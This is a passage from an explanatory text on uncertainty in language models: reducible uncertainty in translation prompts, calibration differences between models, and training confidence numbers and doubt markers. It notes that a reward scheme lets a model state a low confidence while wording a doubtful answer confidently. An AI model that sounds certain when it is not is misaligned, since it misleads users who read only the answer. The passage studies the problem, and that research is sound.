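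The estimate of the reducible part is the difference between the two scores. Suppose there are two prompts and two possible translations. Under the first prompt, the model's expected score is 60 for the first translation and 40 for the second, and under the second prompt these are reversed. Either translation scores 50 on average, but someone who knew which prompt had the right examples could choose the translation with an expected score of 60, so the reducible part is 10 points. If the expected scores were the same under both prompts, the reducible part would be zero. This method resembles pair prediction, except that the prompt contains translations of similar sentences instead of a second answer to the same question.

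GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini improved more when the longer prompts went to the sentences with the most reducible uncertainty than when they went to randomly chosen sentences. Choosing sentences by total uncertainty didn't always beat choosing them at random. A sentence may have several good translations, and more examples won't help the model predict which one the official translator chose.

The method worked less well with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose calibration error on these tasks was 0.303, compared with 0.104 for GPT-4o mini and 0.083 for GPT-4o. This is possibly because the estimate depends on examples the model invents, so a model with poor beliefs about translation also poorly estimates what it would learn from real examples. The experiment shows that reducible uncertainty can help a developer choose between sentences, but not that a sentence whose reducible uncertainty is estimated at 10 points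 would gain 10 points from more examples.

### A low number beside a confident sentence

Users often see a model's answer without a number showing how confident it is. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The disagreement between them suggests that the model didn't know, but a user who saw only one answer would have no warning. The model's probabilities may even have been well calibrated, with a very low probability for each date, but a plainly stated date looks the same whether its probability is 99 per cent or less than 1 per cent.

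Training a model to state a more accurate confidence number doesn't necessarily change how certain its wording sounds. The reward used by Damani and colleagues depends only on the answer and the number, so a model can earn the full reward while explaining a doubtful answer in confident language. Guo and colleagues compared their model's word probabilities before and after training and found by far the largest change at the number, with only small changes at each word of the reasoning. Those small changes add up over a long answer, and some of the trained model's answers did express doubt. Asked when Spanish Town became Jamaica's capital, the model wrote that it wasn't sure the town had ever been the capital, then answered 1704 with a confidence of 5 per cent. The correct date is 1534, and anyone who copied only the final answer would have missed both the written doubt and the low confidence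 number.

A less specific answer can sometimes fix this. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the year has less than a 0.3 per cent chance of being right if it names a day, but about a 25 per cent chance if it says "sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer is still probably wrong, so "I don't know" would be better here. But if the model had good evidence for autumn and none about the day, "sometime in autumn" would be both informative and honest. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for that answer when the test asks for an exact date.

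Guo and colleagues also trained a second model to put the warning in its text, by writing a marker in its reasoning wherever it seemed unsure. They penalised wrong answers more if they had no marker. Before the training, about 46 per cent of the wrong answers contained a marker. Afterwards about 82 per cent did, but so did about 36 per cent of the right ones. A user who checked only the marked answers would therefore check some that were already correct and miss the wrong ones without a marker. For example, when asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the trained model answered "golf" without a marker, though the correct answer is water polo.
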